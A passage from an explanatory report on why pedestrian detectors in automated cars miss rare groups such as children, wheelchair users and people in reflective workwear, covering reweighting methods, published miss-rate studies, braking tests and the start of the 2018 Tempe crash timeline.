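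Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, estimates these labels. It trains a network normally, clusters that network's features within each class, and then trains a new network by group DRO with the clusters as groups. In their mathematical model, where each subclass forms its own bell-shaped cluster, estimated labels are nearly as good as true ones. With either, quadrupling the number of training images roughly halves the gap between the network's worst-subclass error and the lowest achievable one.

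Clusters in real data are less tidy. These are the results for the four datasets on which Sohoni and colleagues tested their clustering, given as AUCs for skin lesions and accuracies for the rest.

| Data and subclass | Subclass, ordinary training | Subclass, GEORGE | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst subclass | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
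| Handwritten digits, worst subclass | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| CelebA, worst subclass | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Skin lesions without a colored patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.957 | 0.927 |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

On CelebA, group DRO with the true subclass labels reached 89.3%, so GEORGE closed only about a quarter of the gap. The cluster that best matched blond men consisted mostly of women, and their errors dominated the average that group DRO was meant to reduce. When the researchers clustered features from the pretrained network BiT, which separated the men much better, GEORGE reached 87.3%. Overall accuracy then fell to 91.5%, compared with 92.8% for group DRO with the true labels.

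The 87.3% figure shows that better clusters can help, but BiT gave worse results on the other datasets. Sohoni and colleagues left automatic selection between the two kinds of features to future work.

Poor clusters can't be the reason that GEORGE did not help on the skin lesions, because group DRO with the true labels scored 0.923 and 0.875 on the two subclasses, almost exactly the same as ordinary training. The biopsy group consists of lesions that doctors could not judge by eye, and the photographs may not contain enough information. Both methods still lowered the overall AUC, GEORGE by 0.03 and group DRO by 0.024.

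### Simpler methods from 2021 and 2022

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid clustering in *Just Train Twice*. They train a first network briefly, list the training images it misclassifies, and then train a second network with each of those images counted λ times. The first training has to be short because a network that fits every training image leaves no errors to list.

Suppose the first network makes the errors from the earlier example, missing 100 of 200 people in workwear and 196 of 9,800 others. With λ = 20, the 296 errors count as 5,920 images and the remaining 9,704 images count once each, for a total of 15,624. People in workwear account for 2,100 of these (100 × 20 plus 100), which raises their share from 2% to 13% without anyone having to identify them.

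Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over four image and text tasks. However, all four tasks had a known misleading cue, so the rare groups made up a large part of the errors. Where most errors come from wrong labels or half-hidden people, the method gives more weight to those examples instead. Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem at Waymo, where adding the tracks on which their detector was most wrong did not help with large vehicles.

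An even simpler approach is to balance the groups, either by giving each the same total weight or by discarding images from the larger groups until all are the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing roughly matched more elaborate methods on the usual benchmarks. But when a subclass is very rare, discarding images removes most of the data. To balance 200 images of people in workwear against 9,800 images of other people, developers would have to discard 9,600.

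Last-layer retraining avoids most of this waste. Developers train the whole network on all the images, then retrain only the final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this can match or beat methods that retrain the whole network. A network that relies on backgrounds often still has features that describe the bird, so retraining only has to change how the final layer weights them. If training has merged a subclass's features with those of another class, a new final layer can't separate them.

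Later researchers found that retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the held-out images are not fully balanced. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, from 2025, tested whether this is because the held-out images counteract neural collapse and found no support for the idea. It attributes the gains mainly to better balance between groups in the held-out data, which some methods achieve indirectly without group labels. Many of these seemingly different methods therefore work mainly by giving rare groups more weight.

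### Choosing a network without subclass labels

Even methods that train without subclass labels usually need them to choose the final network. Developers train with several settings, save the network at several points, and keep the version that does best on a validation set. Just Train Twice, for example, uses group labels in the validation set to choose λ and the length of the first training. Developers who select by average accuracy instead may discard the version that protects the rare subclass.

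Sohoni and colleagues measured the effect on Waterbirds by changing only the rule for choosing among saved networks.

| Training | Rule for choosing | Worst-subclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average accuracy | 63.3% |
| Ordinary | True worst-subclass accuracy | 68.8% |
| GEORGE | Accuracy on the worst cluster | 76.2% |
| GEORGE | Accuracy on the worst cluster, with more rare images in the validation set | 83.3% |
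| GEORGE | True worst-subclass accuracy | 83.8% |

Knowing the true subclasses at this stage alone added 5.5 points for ordinary training and 7.6 for GEORGE. A validation set with a larger share of rare images helped almost as much as the labels, probably because the rare birds then made up more of the worst cluster. Teams can raise that share without knowing which images are rare, for instance by validating on recordings from roadworks as well as from ordinary streets. GEORGE's improvement from 63.3% to 76.2% requires no subclass labels at any stage, but the same method does much better with them.

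Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a network than for training it. *Change is Hard* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), the largest comparison, tested 20 methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained networks. The methods improved worst-group accuracy mainly on data with a misleading cue or an imbalance between classes, and did little for groups that were merely rare within their class. They may therefore do little to help a detector find people in reflective workwear, unless it also relies on a misleading cue such as the pavement.

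*Change is Hard* also found that choosing the network with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels. This method is less promising for people in reflective workwear, because a group that makes up 2% of a class barely affects the class's accuracy. Developers would do better to label some validation images, at least for the groups they can name. Fifty or a hundred labeled people are far too few to train a detector but enough to reveal a large gap in accuracy.

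### When a smaller gap is not an improvement

Extra images and extra weight address rarity, but they can't add information that the sensor did not record. Group DRO can do harm when a subclass is inherently hard. Suppose that no network can get the loss on heavily hidden pedestrians below 0.7. The worst-group loss is then at least 0.7. Two networks that both reach 0.7 on this group are equally good by this measure, even if one has a loss of 0.1 on everyone else and the other has a loss of 0.6. In practice, the group weights keep shifting towards the hidden pedestrians, and accuracy on the others falls for no benefit. Wrong labels have the same effect, because a network can reduce the loss on them only by memorising the mistakes.

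The results for skin lesions fit this pattern. A team could check whether it has the same problem by labeling the subclass and training once with the true labels, as Sohoni and colleagues did. If that does not help, more reweighting will not either, and the team needs a better sensor or a different view of the person.

Even when a method helps the rare group, it can reduce accuracy on the majority. On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass by 12.9 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Birds on the unusual background make up only about 5% of the images. If both rare subclasses gained 12.9 points, that would raise the average by about 0.6 points, so accuracy on the other 95% must have fallen by about 2.4 points. The new network would then have misclassified three or four more common birds for each additional rare bird it got right.

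With pedestrians, the same exchange would mean missing more people in total to miss fewer in one group. Some people would accept this to spread the danger more evenly and others would not, but a report that gives only the gap between groups hides this choice. The gap would also shrink if a detector got worse at finding everyone else. Collecting more examples of the rare group is less likely to force this trade-off, because the majority's images keep their influence and the network has more to learn from. If developers reweight, they can compare the number of people missed in each group before and after, at the same rate of false positives, and reject a version that reduces the gap only by missing more people in the other groups.

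## Which pedestrians detectors miss

Testers need images labeled by group to compare how many people a detector misses in each group. Driving datasets often lose these labels by merging people into one class. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) labeled 23 kinds of object in Boston and Singapore, including several types of pedestrian and mobility device, but kept only ten classes for its detection benchmark. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) used nuImages, a related collection of single images, and had a class for construction vehicles but none for construction workers. Its single "pedestrian" class contained 135,870 people for training and 32,710 for validation.

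Datasets also differ in whom they label as pedestrians. *InfraParis* (2023) puts wheelchair users in the same class as drivers of open-top cars and people on bicycles, skateboards and horses. Whether a miss rate for pedestrians includes wheelchair users therefore depends on the dataset.

*ROADWork* (2024), a collection of images from roadworks, gives workers and police officers their own labels. Its counts for 16 US cities total 3,631 workers and 134 police officers. San Antonio supplied 42 of the officers, while Houston, Indianapolis and Jacksonville supplied none, so a test set from one of those three cities could not show whether a detector recognises police officers.

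Some researchers have since added the missing labels. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) recorded the age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets. They found children, wheelchair users and people on devices such as scooters "extremely underrepresented". They left out people who appear very small in the image, because annotators disagree more about them, so labels of this kind are of little use for studying distant pedestrians.

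### Age, sex and skin tone

The most detailed comparison of these groups has two versions with different results. Li, Sarro and colleagues released the first in 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* and the final one in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The figures below come from the final version unless stated otherwise.

Two annotators labeled people in test images from four datasets, and a third person settled disagreements. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hidden.

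| Dataset | Adults | Children | Share of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 4,568 | 233 | 4.9% |
| EuroCity Persons, day | 4,498 | 100 | 2.2% |
| EuroCity Persons, night | 4,165 | 68 | 1.6% |
| BDD100K | 6,293 | 190 | 2.9% |
| All | 19,524 | 591 | 2.9% |

The researchers then ran eight existing detectors on the images. The next table gives their miss rates. The first four detect many kinds of object, and the other four are specialised for pedestrians.

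| Detector | Adults | Children | Male | Female | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 30.9% | 32.9% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 33.5% | 35.3% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
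| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 29.8% | 31.0% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.32% | 21.52% | 30.15% | 29.71% |

On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results, although the tests are not independent, because all eight detectors were tested on the same children.

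The average combines general detectors, which missed about 9% of adults and 35% of children, with specialised ones, which missed about 38% and 53%. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rates for both groups but also the largest relative gap, missing children about five times as often as adults. The specialised detectors missed children about 1.4 times as often as adults.

The average miss rates for male and female pedestrians differed by 1.19 points, which was not significant. The detectors missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, but by an average of only 0.44 points. Three of the general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Only BDD100K, a collection of US street scenes, had skin-tone labels, and those labels covered just 789 dark-skinned people.

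The 2023 version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. Both versions describe the same 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the change probably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors. The gap for children changed little, from 19.67 to 20.14 points. Interia's Polish news report *Autonomiczne pojazdy z potężnym problemem. Gorzej "widzą" dwie grupy ludzi* repeats the old skin-tone figure, which the final version does not support.

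In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested the detector DETR on photographs with skin-tone labels and found that the results depended on which photographs they included. Across all the photographs, DETR detected light-skinned people more reliably. In the photographs where everyone had the same skin tone, it detected dark-skinned people more reliably, although it was still more confident in its correct detections of light-skinned people. They suggest that the mix of people in a picture affects the result.

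### Darkness and rain

Detectors miss more people of every group at night. These are the averages for the eight detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The difference in miss rate between male and female pedestrians was almost zero by day and 3.4 points at night, when it was significant for six of the eight detectors. At night, detectors again missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, but the 3.2-point gap was not significant. The 2023 version had instead reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 7.14 points by day and 9.86 at night.

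The age gap was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, both larger than the overall gap of 20.1. The night images contain about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children, so the higher miss rate at night raises the overall rate for adults more. If 26% of the children had also appeared at night, the overall gap would have been about 23 points.

The evidence that darkness widens the age gap is weaker. The percentages imply that the night images contained only 71 children, so chance could easily shift their miss rate by ten points. The rain sample was even smaller, apparently just 20 children based on the reported miss rates. Li and colleagues note that three of the specialised detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain, but the average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather, so the loss of significance probably reflects the small sample.

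### Posture and hidden body parts

Pedestrians differ in posture as well as in age, sex and skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used body joints marked in the EuroCity Persons images to compare how well eight detectors found people in different postures. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose design. A program classified legs as "aligned" if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together, which usually means that the person is standing still. It also recorded whether an elbow was bent by at least 90 degrees, which way the person faced, and which of 17 joints were hidden.

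With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The differences between groups were as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs aligned, compared with legs apart or bent | +6.8 points |
| Elbows straight, compared with bent | +4.9 points |
| Seen from the side, compared with the front | +3.0 points |
| Seen from the side, compared with the back | +6.3 points |
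| A lower-body joint hidden, compared with visible | +21.1 points |
| An arm or shoulder joint hidden, compared with visible | +12.2 points |
| Part of the face or an ear hidden, compared with visible | +4.7 points |

Detectors have high miss rates for people whose legs are hidden, such as someone standing behind a parked car, and for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. These groups include people whom a car is especially likely to hit.

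The groups that the detectors missed most often were not always the rare ones. About 75% of the pedestrians had straight elbows, but the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. People seen from the back were the smallest of the three viewing groups, at 30%, and had the lowest miss rate. This matches the result for X-rays of metal implants.

With nearly 195,000 people, even trivial differences are statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference between two proportions regardless of the number of people:

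h = 2 · (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The average h was 0.16 for leg position, 0.12 for elbows and about 0.55 for a hidden ankle or knee. The same formula gives 0.43 for the average miss rates of children and adults in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The age gap is therefore much closer in size to the effect of a hidden ankle or knee than to the effect of posture, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and detectors.

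Extra training can reduce one gap and widen another. At a threshold of 0.75, training the small version of YOLOv12 further on CityPersons cut the gap for aligned legs from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and from the back grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

### People with mobility aids

Very few images exist for testing detectors on people with wheelchairs, walkers or canes. Liu and colleagues list three other datasets devoted to mobility aids in their paper on PMMA, the collection of staged outdoor recordings. One has about 2,800 images but is not public, another has images from inside a hospital, and the third comes from a simulator.

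They trained seven detectors to tell nine categories of pedestrian apart. The table gives mean average precision, out of 100, for the three with the best overall results.

| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mobility aid | 44.1 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| Cane | 8.8 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| Walker, walking | 34.4 | 52.2 | 23.8 |
| Walker, resting | 53.9 | 48.6 | 45.6 |
| Wheelchair, self-propelled | 72.2 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
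| Pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| Wheelchair user and pusher together | 74.4 | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Pusher alone | 59.9 | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| Wheelchair user with a pusher | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.3 |

A cane is thin, and the detectors often confused people who had one with people who had no mobility aid, so the low scores for cane users do not mean that the detectors missed them. This confusion counts as an error here, but it would not affect a car that only needs the locations of pedestrians.

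The high scores for wheelchair users are also a poor guide to ordinary detectors, because the tested detectors had trained on the same three wheelchairs in the same parking lot, and some of the test images came from a recording that also supplied training images. A detector that has seen hardly any wheelchairs might do much worse. The people in the recordings were graduate students acting the roles, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, well above a car's cameras. Liu and colleagues have shown that a detector can learn to recognise wheelchair users from enough examples, but not how often current driving systems miss them.

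### Whether size explains the gap for children

Children are rare in driving datasets, but they are also small, and detectors miss small objects more often. Li and colleagues favor size as the explanation. They show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have smaller bounding boxes, but they do not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels.

Differences in pixel height alone could produce almost exactly the average gap the study found between adults and children. Suppose a detector misses 50% of people under 100 pixels tall and 5% of taller people, regardless of age. If 42% of adults and 86% of children are under 100 pixels, it will miss about 24% of adults and 44% of children, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

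Li and colleagues tested whether the small number of children in the test images affected their result. They removed up to 80% of the adults from those images, and the gap between adults and children stayed about the same. This rules out the imbalance in the test data as the cause, but removing adults at test time doesn't change what the detectors learned. To test the effect of rarity in the training data, researchers would have to train detectors with different numbers of children and compare them on the same test images.

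Pathiraja and colleagues come closer to separating size from age. In the driving simulator CARLA, they filled a town with copies of one person at a time, and DETR found small, child-sized people less reliably than larger ones. They grouped the detected people by the area of their bounding boxes to estimate distance. In the group closest to the car, the difference in detection between body sizes disappeared.

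This supports the size explanation, but the comparison by distance used the detector's average confidence in people it had correctly found. The comparison left out the people the detector missed, so it can't show that the number missed was equal too. Each body-size group also contained only three simulated people.

The studies control for different things, and only two of them compare children with adults.

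| Study | Height in pixels | Distance | Hidden body parts | Children and adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | At least 50 | No | Little or nothing hidden | Yes |
| Khoshkdahan and colleagues | Tests repeated above 110 | No | Compared joint by joint | No |
| Pathiraja and colleagues | Grouped by box area | Estimated from box area | People out of sight excluded | Yes, simulated |
| Feifel and colleagues | Divided at 190 | Estimated from height | Separate categories | No |

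When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests on people over 110 pixels tall, every difference between postures stayed in the same direction, and the average differences changed by less than 1.5 points. Size therefore doesn't explain those differences. The same check would be simple to run on photographs of children, but none of these studies includes it.

Even if size explained the whole gap in miss rates between children and adults, children would still be in more danger. A car needs to recognise a child from as far away as an adult, and at the same distance the child covers fewer pixels. Researchers can compare people of equal pixel height to learn why a detector misses children, but they need to compare people at equal distance to learn how much more often it misses children when the car has the same room to stop.

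### Testing on the people a car could hit

Feifel and colleagues propose choosing test pedestrians by the distance a car needs to stop. They calculate this distance as

d = 2 m + 4 m + v² / (2·μ·g) + v·t

The first two terms are a safety margin and the length from the car's rear axle to its front. The third is the braking distance at speed v, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tires and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The last is the distance the car covers in the time t its software takes to process the image. At 30 km/h, with μ = 0.3 and t = 0.4 seconds, the last two terms round up to 12 and 4 metres, for a total of 22 metres.

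In CityPersons images, an adult 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high, so Feifel and colleagues count clearly visible people of at least that pixel height as foreground and smaller ones as background. They put partly hidden people into separate categories according to whether objects, other people or both block the view. The CityPersons validation images contain 348 people in the foreground and 1,269 in the background.

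They trained four detector designs 11 times each and compared their scores on these groups with those on the usual "reasonable" subset. The figures are miss rates in percent, averaged in the benchmark's usual way.

| Design | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 10.4 |
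| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |

The usual score ranks the designs in the same order as the background score, because most people in the "reasonable" subset are far away. FPN-ResNet-50 comes last on the usual score but second in the foreground. Some of the foreground differences may be due to chance, but a developer who relied on the usual score could still reject a detector that does comparatively well on the nearest people.

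At a very low confidence threshold of 0.01, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found everyone in the foreground, and the other seven missed at most one person. But detecting as many foreground pedestrians as possible also produced false positives unrelated to any person. Even the best detector by this measure produced about one for every two images, which is far too many if each one makes a car brake.

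The result is also weak evidence about children. If children made up 5% of the foreground, as in the CityPersons images that Li and colleagues labeled, there would be about 17 of them. A detector that misses 16% of children on average would have about a 5% chance of finding all 17.

A fixed minimum pixel height also excludes some nearby children. At 22 metres, a child 1.1 metres tall would be about 123 pixels high and would count as background. The child would reach 190 pixels at about 14 metres, which, by the same calculation, is too close for the car to stop. At 50 km/h, the formula gives a stopping distance of 45 metres, where an adult would be about 93 pixels high and the child about 60. Feifel and colleagues expect depth information to improve their categories. With measured distances, a test could include everyone within the stopping distance, whatever their height.

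### From research detectors to cars on the road

Jie Zhang, a co-author of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, told reporters that carmakers do not disclose the details of their pedestrian detection software. According to Interia, Zhang was almost certain that this software has the same problems, because it is usually based on the open-source software that the study tested.

A shared design is weaker evidence than this suggests, because what a detector misses also depends on its training data, as the further training of YOLOv12 shows. A company may have far more images of children than the public datasets do. The studies also score each image separately, whereas a car's cameras capture a person in many successive frames, so the detector may find them in a later one.

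Interia also reports a reply from Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp, who said that the company's cars use LiDAR and radar as well as cameras, and that it uses representative data to train its software specifically to classify people and respond to their behavior. Cruise and Tesla did not answer requests for comment.

LiDAR should help at night because it supplies its own light. But small pedestrians are still at a disadvantage, since a child reflects fewer laser points than an adult at the same distance. Rare subclasses also remain a problem. The LiDAR detector that Jiang and colleagues tested at Waymo did far worse on the rarest pedestrians than on pedestrians overall. It was a research detector from 2022, so its results do not describe Waymo's current cars.

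Waymo's reply, as reported, includes no miss rates for children or any other group. Outsiders can test complete cars without access to the software, for example in braking tests with reflective clothing, but such tests cover only a few situations. Companies could provide much stronger evidence by publishing how often their systems fail to detect children and adults at the same distances, and how many children their tests included.

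## When a misclassified pedestrian becomes a collision

Most of a detector's misses do no harm. The person may be on the pavement, or the detector may find them in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. A miss leads to a collision only if several other things go wrong after it.

| Step | What must hold for the chain to continue |
|---|---|
| One missed frame | The person is in view, but the detector reports nothing or reports something else |
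| Repeated misses | The error lasts until the car no longer has room to stop |
| No compensation | No other sensor, tracking program or general rule (such as slowing down at roadworks) makes the car react |
| Late braking | The car brakes too late or not at all, and the driver, if there is one, does not step in |
| Contact | The person is in the car's path and does not get out of it in time |

The probability of a collision is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given the earlier ones. If the later probabilities are small, a car can be fairly safe even with a mediocre detector. A rare subclass is dangerous because whatever caused the first miss, such as a reflective jacket, is still there in the next frame and may cause the other safeguards to fail too.

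### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of missing a person in any frame, and misses are independent between frames. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in 90% of frames and everyone else in about 9% of frames. The average miss rate is still about 10%. For a person in the small group, even with independent frames, the probability of ten misses in a row is

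0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

About one in 290 pedestrians would then go undetected for ten frames, roughly 35 million times as many as in the first case. A tester who scores every frame separately, as the studies of miss rates for children did, would get the same average in both cases.

Misses in consecutive frames are correlated for any pedestrian. A person half-hidden by a van will probably still be half-hidden a tenth of a second later. If the average miss rate is 10% but each miss makes another miss in the next frame 90% likely, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%, so the estimate of one in ten billion is far too low even without a rare subclass. But the van stops blocking the view as the car approaches, while a pedestrian misclassified because of a jacket is still wearing it.

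The number of detections a car can miss and still stop in time depends on its speed and its distance from the pedestrian. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a person 25 metres away, its camera takes ten frames a second, and its brakes respond half a second after detection, slowing it at 7 m/s². The speed at impact is √(v² − 2·a·d), where v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration, and d is the distance left when braking starts.

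| Frames missed before detection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stops 4.3 metres short |
| 3 | Stops 0.1 metres short |
| 5 | Hits the person at 22 km/h |
| 10 | Hits the person at 42 km/h |

In this scenario, five consecutive misses are enough to cause a collision. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of five in a row is one in 100,000 for a pedestrian the detector has a 10% chance of missing in each frame, and 59% for one it has a 90% chance of missing.

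### Sensors and fleets that fail together

A second sensor can prevent a misclassification from leading to a collision, but how much it helps depends on whether it fails on the same people as the first. Suppose a camera system and a LiDAR system each overlook 1% of pedestrians for too long. If their failures are unrelated, both overlook one person in 10,000.

Now suppose that each system fails on 80% of the people in a group that makes up 1% of pedestrians, and on 0.2% of everyone else. Each still fails on 1% of people overall, but both fail on about 64 people in 10,000, even if their failures within the group are unrelated.

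LiDAR and cameras measure different things, so there is good reason to expect them to fail differently. But if the networks that interpret their data are trained on recordings of the same drives, those networks can still have the same gaps, as can the parallel models in Aslam and colleagues' design.

Cars that share software also share its errors. Suppose that 1% of possible designs would fail to recognise a certain kind of road worker, and that each of 1,000 cars meets one such worker. If every car had a different design, about ten would fail. If all have the same design, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but if the shared design has the error, every car that passes puts these workers at risk. A shared error is easier to repair, though, because one update can correct it in the whole fleet.

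### Braking tests with reflective clothing

Tests of complete cars cover most of the chain at once, because they measure whether the car brakes. They test automatic emergency braking, which is meant to brake when the driver does not react. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports tests of three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark. An adult-sized dummy crossed in front of the car in black clothing, white clothing, a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

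The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The next table shows how much, on average, these two cars slowed before impact when using low beams. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
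| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru Forester stopped in every run except one, with strips and 10 lux of lighting, in which it still slowed by 82%.

At 20 lux, the lighting level that the US government recommends for crossings, adding strips to black clothing reduced the Mazda's braking from 84% to zero and the Honda's from 39% to zero. The dummy, speed and lighting were the same. The Honda also did not brake at all for the reflective jacket, but the Mazda braked more for it than for black clothing in two of the three lighting conditions. "People in reflective clothing" is therefore too broad a group to describe the Mazda's failure.

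For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) made 167 runs, with no more than three for each combination of conditions and crossing direction. They did not test the differences for statistical significance. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not the complete absence of braking for the strips at all three lighting levels.

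One suggested explanation is that the strips may break up the outline of a body, so that the system detects separate pieces instead of a person. The tests don't show whether the sensors or the software were at fault. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars that did not respond to the strips had radar. The strips were on black clothing, whereas real workwear has them on bright fluorescent fabric, which might make the outline easier to recognise.

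The German motoring club ADAC tested workwear in autumn 2026 using six cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. For each car and scenario, it first found the highest speed at which the car could avoid a dummy without reflective clothing at night, then changed the clothing. The speeds differed between cars, so the results can't be used to rank the cars. ADAC's announcement does not give the speeds.

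| Dummy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
| Adult in standard reflective workwear | Almost all failed to recognise the dummy or did so much too late |
| Child in dark clothing | All six recognised the child |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school backpack | Almost all failed |

The Mercedes was the only car that recognised a child in reflective clothing running out from behind a parked car. But according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, it was unreliable with workwear. It warned too late or braked only partly, and did not always prevent a collision.

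ADAC tested cars at the highest speed from which they could stop, so recognising the dummy a few frames later is enough to cause a collision. Some of the cars that braked too late might have stopped from a lower speed. A collision in the test therefore doesn't prove that the car never recognised the dummy, though this doesn't weaken the finding that clothing matters.

ADAC thinks the likely cause is the software that classifies road users, not the sensors, and that updates could fix many of the cars. The Mercedes result partly supports this by showing that a car can recognise the child. In dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, a spokesperson suspects more specifically that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems. Work trousers have such strips but an ordinary vest does not, which would explain why the vest caused no trouble.

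This explanation remains a suspicion, since Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that ADAC did not determine the cause for any individual car. Some of the six cars used only a camera and others combined a camera with radar, so the absence of radar can't be the whole explanation. If a reflective strip overexposed part of the camera image, that would be at least partly a sensor problem. The child dummy was also given a backpack along with the reflective clothing, and the published results do not separate their effects.

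The systems may plausibly fail because people in workwear were rare in the training data, but neither test shows this. Finding out would require the carmakers' data or a retrained system. The tests also don't show how many real collisions the clothing causes. In the United States, the motoring club AAA also tested high-visibility clothing and asked carmakers to make their systems work with all types of clothing. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. In the same tests, cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from none in 2019.

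ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing because it makes them much easier for human drivers to see. ADAC judges this benefit to be far greater than the added risk from an emergency brake that fails to react.

### The crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators had access to what the car did and also to what its software computed, which braking tests do not show.

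*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
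| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

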